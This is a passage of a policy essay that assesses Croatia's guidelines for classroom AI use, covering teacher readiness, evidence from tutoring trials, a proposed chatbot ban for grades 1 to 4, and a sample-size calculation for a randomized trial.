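Supporters of guidance start from the same finding about how pupils use AI and conclude that schools should teach them to use it well. They argue that pupils will need this skill for work and further study, and that it is better to make mistakes in a supervised classroom than alone at home. *Skolen skal ikke beskytte barna mot framtiden, men ruste dem for den* (2026), Kommunal Rapport's Norwegian opinion piece, argues that schools should equip children for the future and not protect them from it. It also expresses concern about how an increasingly polarised debate is affecting teachers and school leaders.

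This argument is convincing for a 16-year-old but much less so for a seven-year-old, who will enter the job market in the 2040s. People can only guess which skills employers will want by then.

Guidance also fails if teachers cannot follow it. The tutor in the Turkish experiment was harmless because teachers had written out solutions and typical mistakes for every problem. In the British trial, a trained person read every message. Ordinary Croatian teachers don't have time for this, and many lack the training, so they may end up supervising something close to the plain chatbot that lowered test scores. Norway makes teachers' competence a condition for pupils' access in grades 8–10. Croatia's guidelines mention continuous professional development only as a possible future priority, so pupils may well start using AI before their teachers are ready.

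Supporters can rightly answer that teachers become competent partly by trying things out, and that a ban would give them no reason to learn. But teachers can try a tool on their own worksheets before they try it with a class.

### Which parts of Croatia's approach hold up

The test of educational value is fairly sound, because the evidence suggests that anyone who wants to use AI should have to justify doing so. The teacher's control over grades is also sound, though more for reasons of fairness than of learning.

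Teachers could apply the value test much more reliably if they checked what pupils can do without the tool. If a class practised percentages with a chatbot for two weeks, a ten-minute paper test with five similar problems would show the teacher whether the pupils had learned anything. The Turkish results suggest that without this check, both the teacher and the pupils will mistake good practice scores for learning.

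The Turkish results also suggest that CARNET's Virtual Learning Assistant would be better than a general chatbot, provided that it withholds answers. That is a low standard, however, and the more important comparison for parents is with an ordinary exercise book.

The weakest part of the guidelines is that they set the same rule for first-graders and school-leavers. CARNET's own AI course starts only in grade 5, so CARNET evidently thought age mattered. A sensible default would bar pupils in the first four grades from using chatbots themselves, with a simple exception for assistive technology, and leave their teachers free to use AI for preparation. These pupils would lose very little, and CARNET could relax the rule if well-designed trials with young children had good results.

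CARNET is unusually well placed to run such a trial with older pupils because it has an assistant in testing, a network of willing schools and a university research team. It could randomly assign classes to practise with the assistant or with ordinary exercises, then test everyone on paper a month later. A simple comparison needs about 390 pupils per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The design effect that reduced the precision of the 2025 survey also applies here. With 20 pupils per class and 15% of the variation in scores lying between classes, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.15 = 3.85, so each group would need roughly 1,500 pupils, or 75 classes. Using pupils' earlier test scores in the analysis would reduce that number considerably. The AI course alone ran in 205 schools, so finding 150 classes should be possible.
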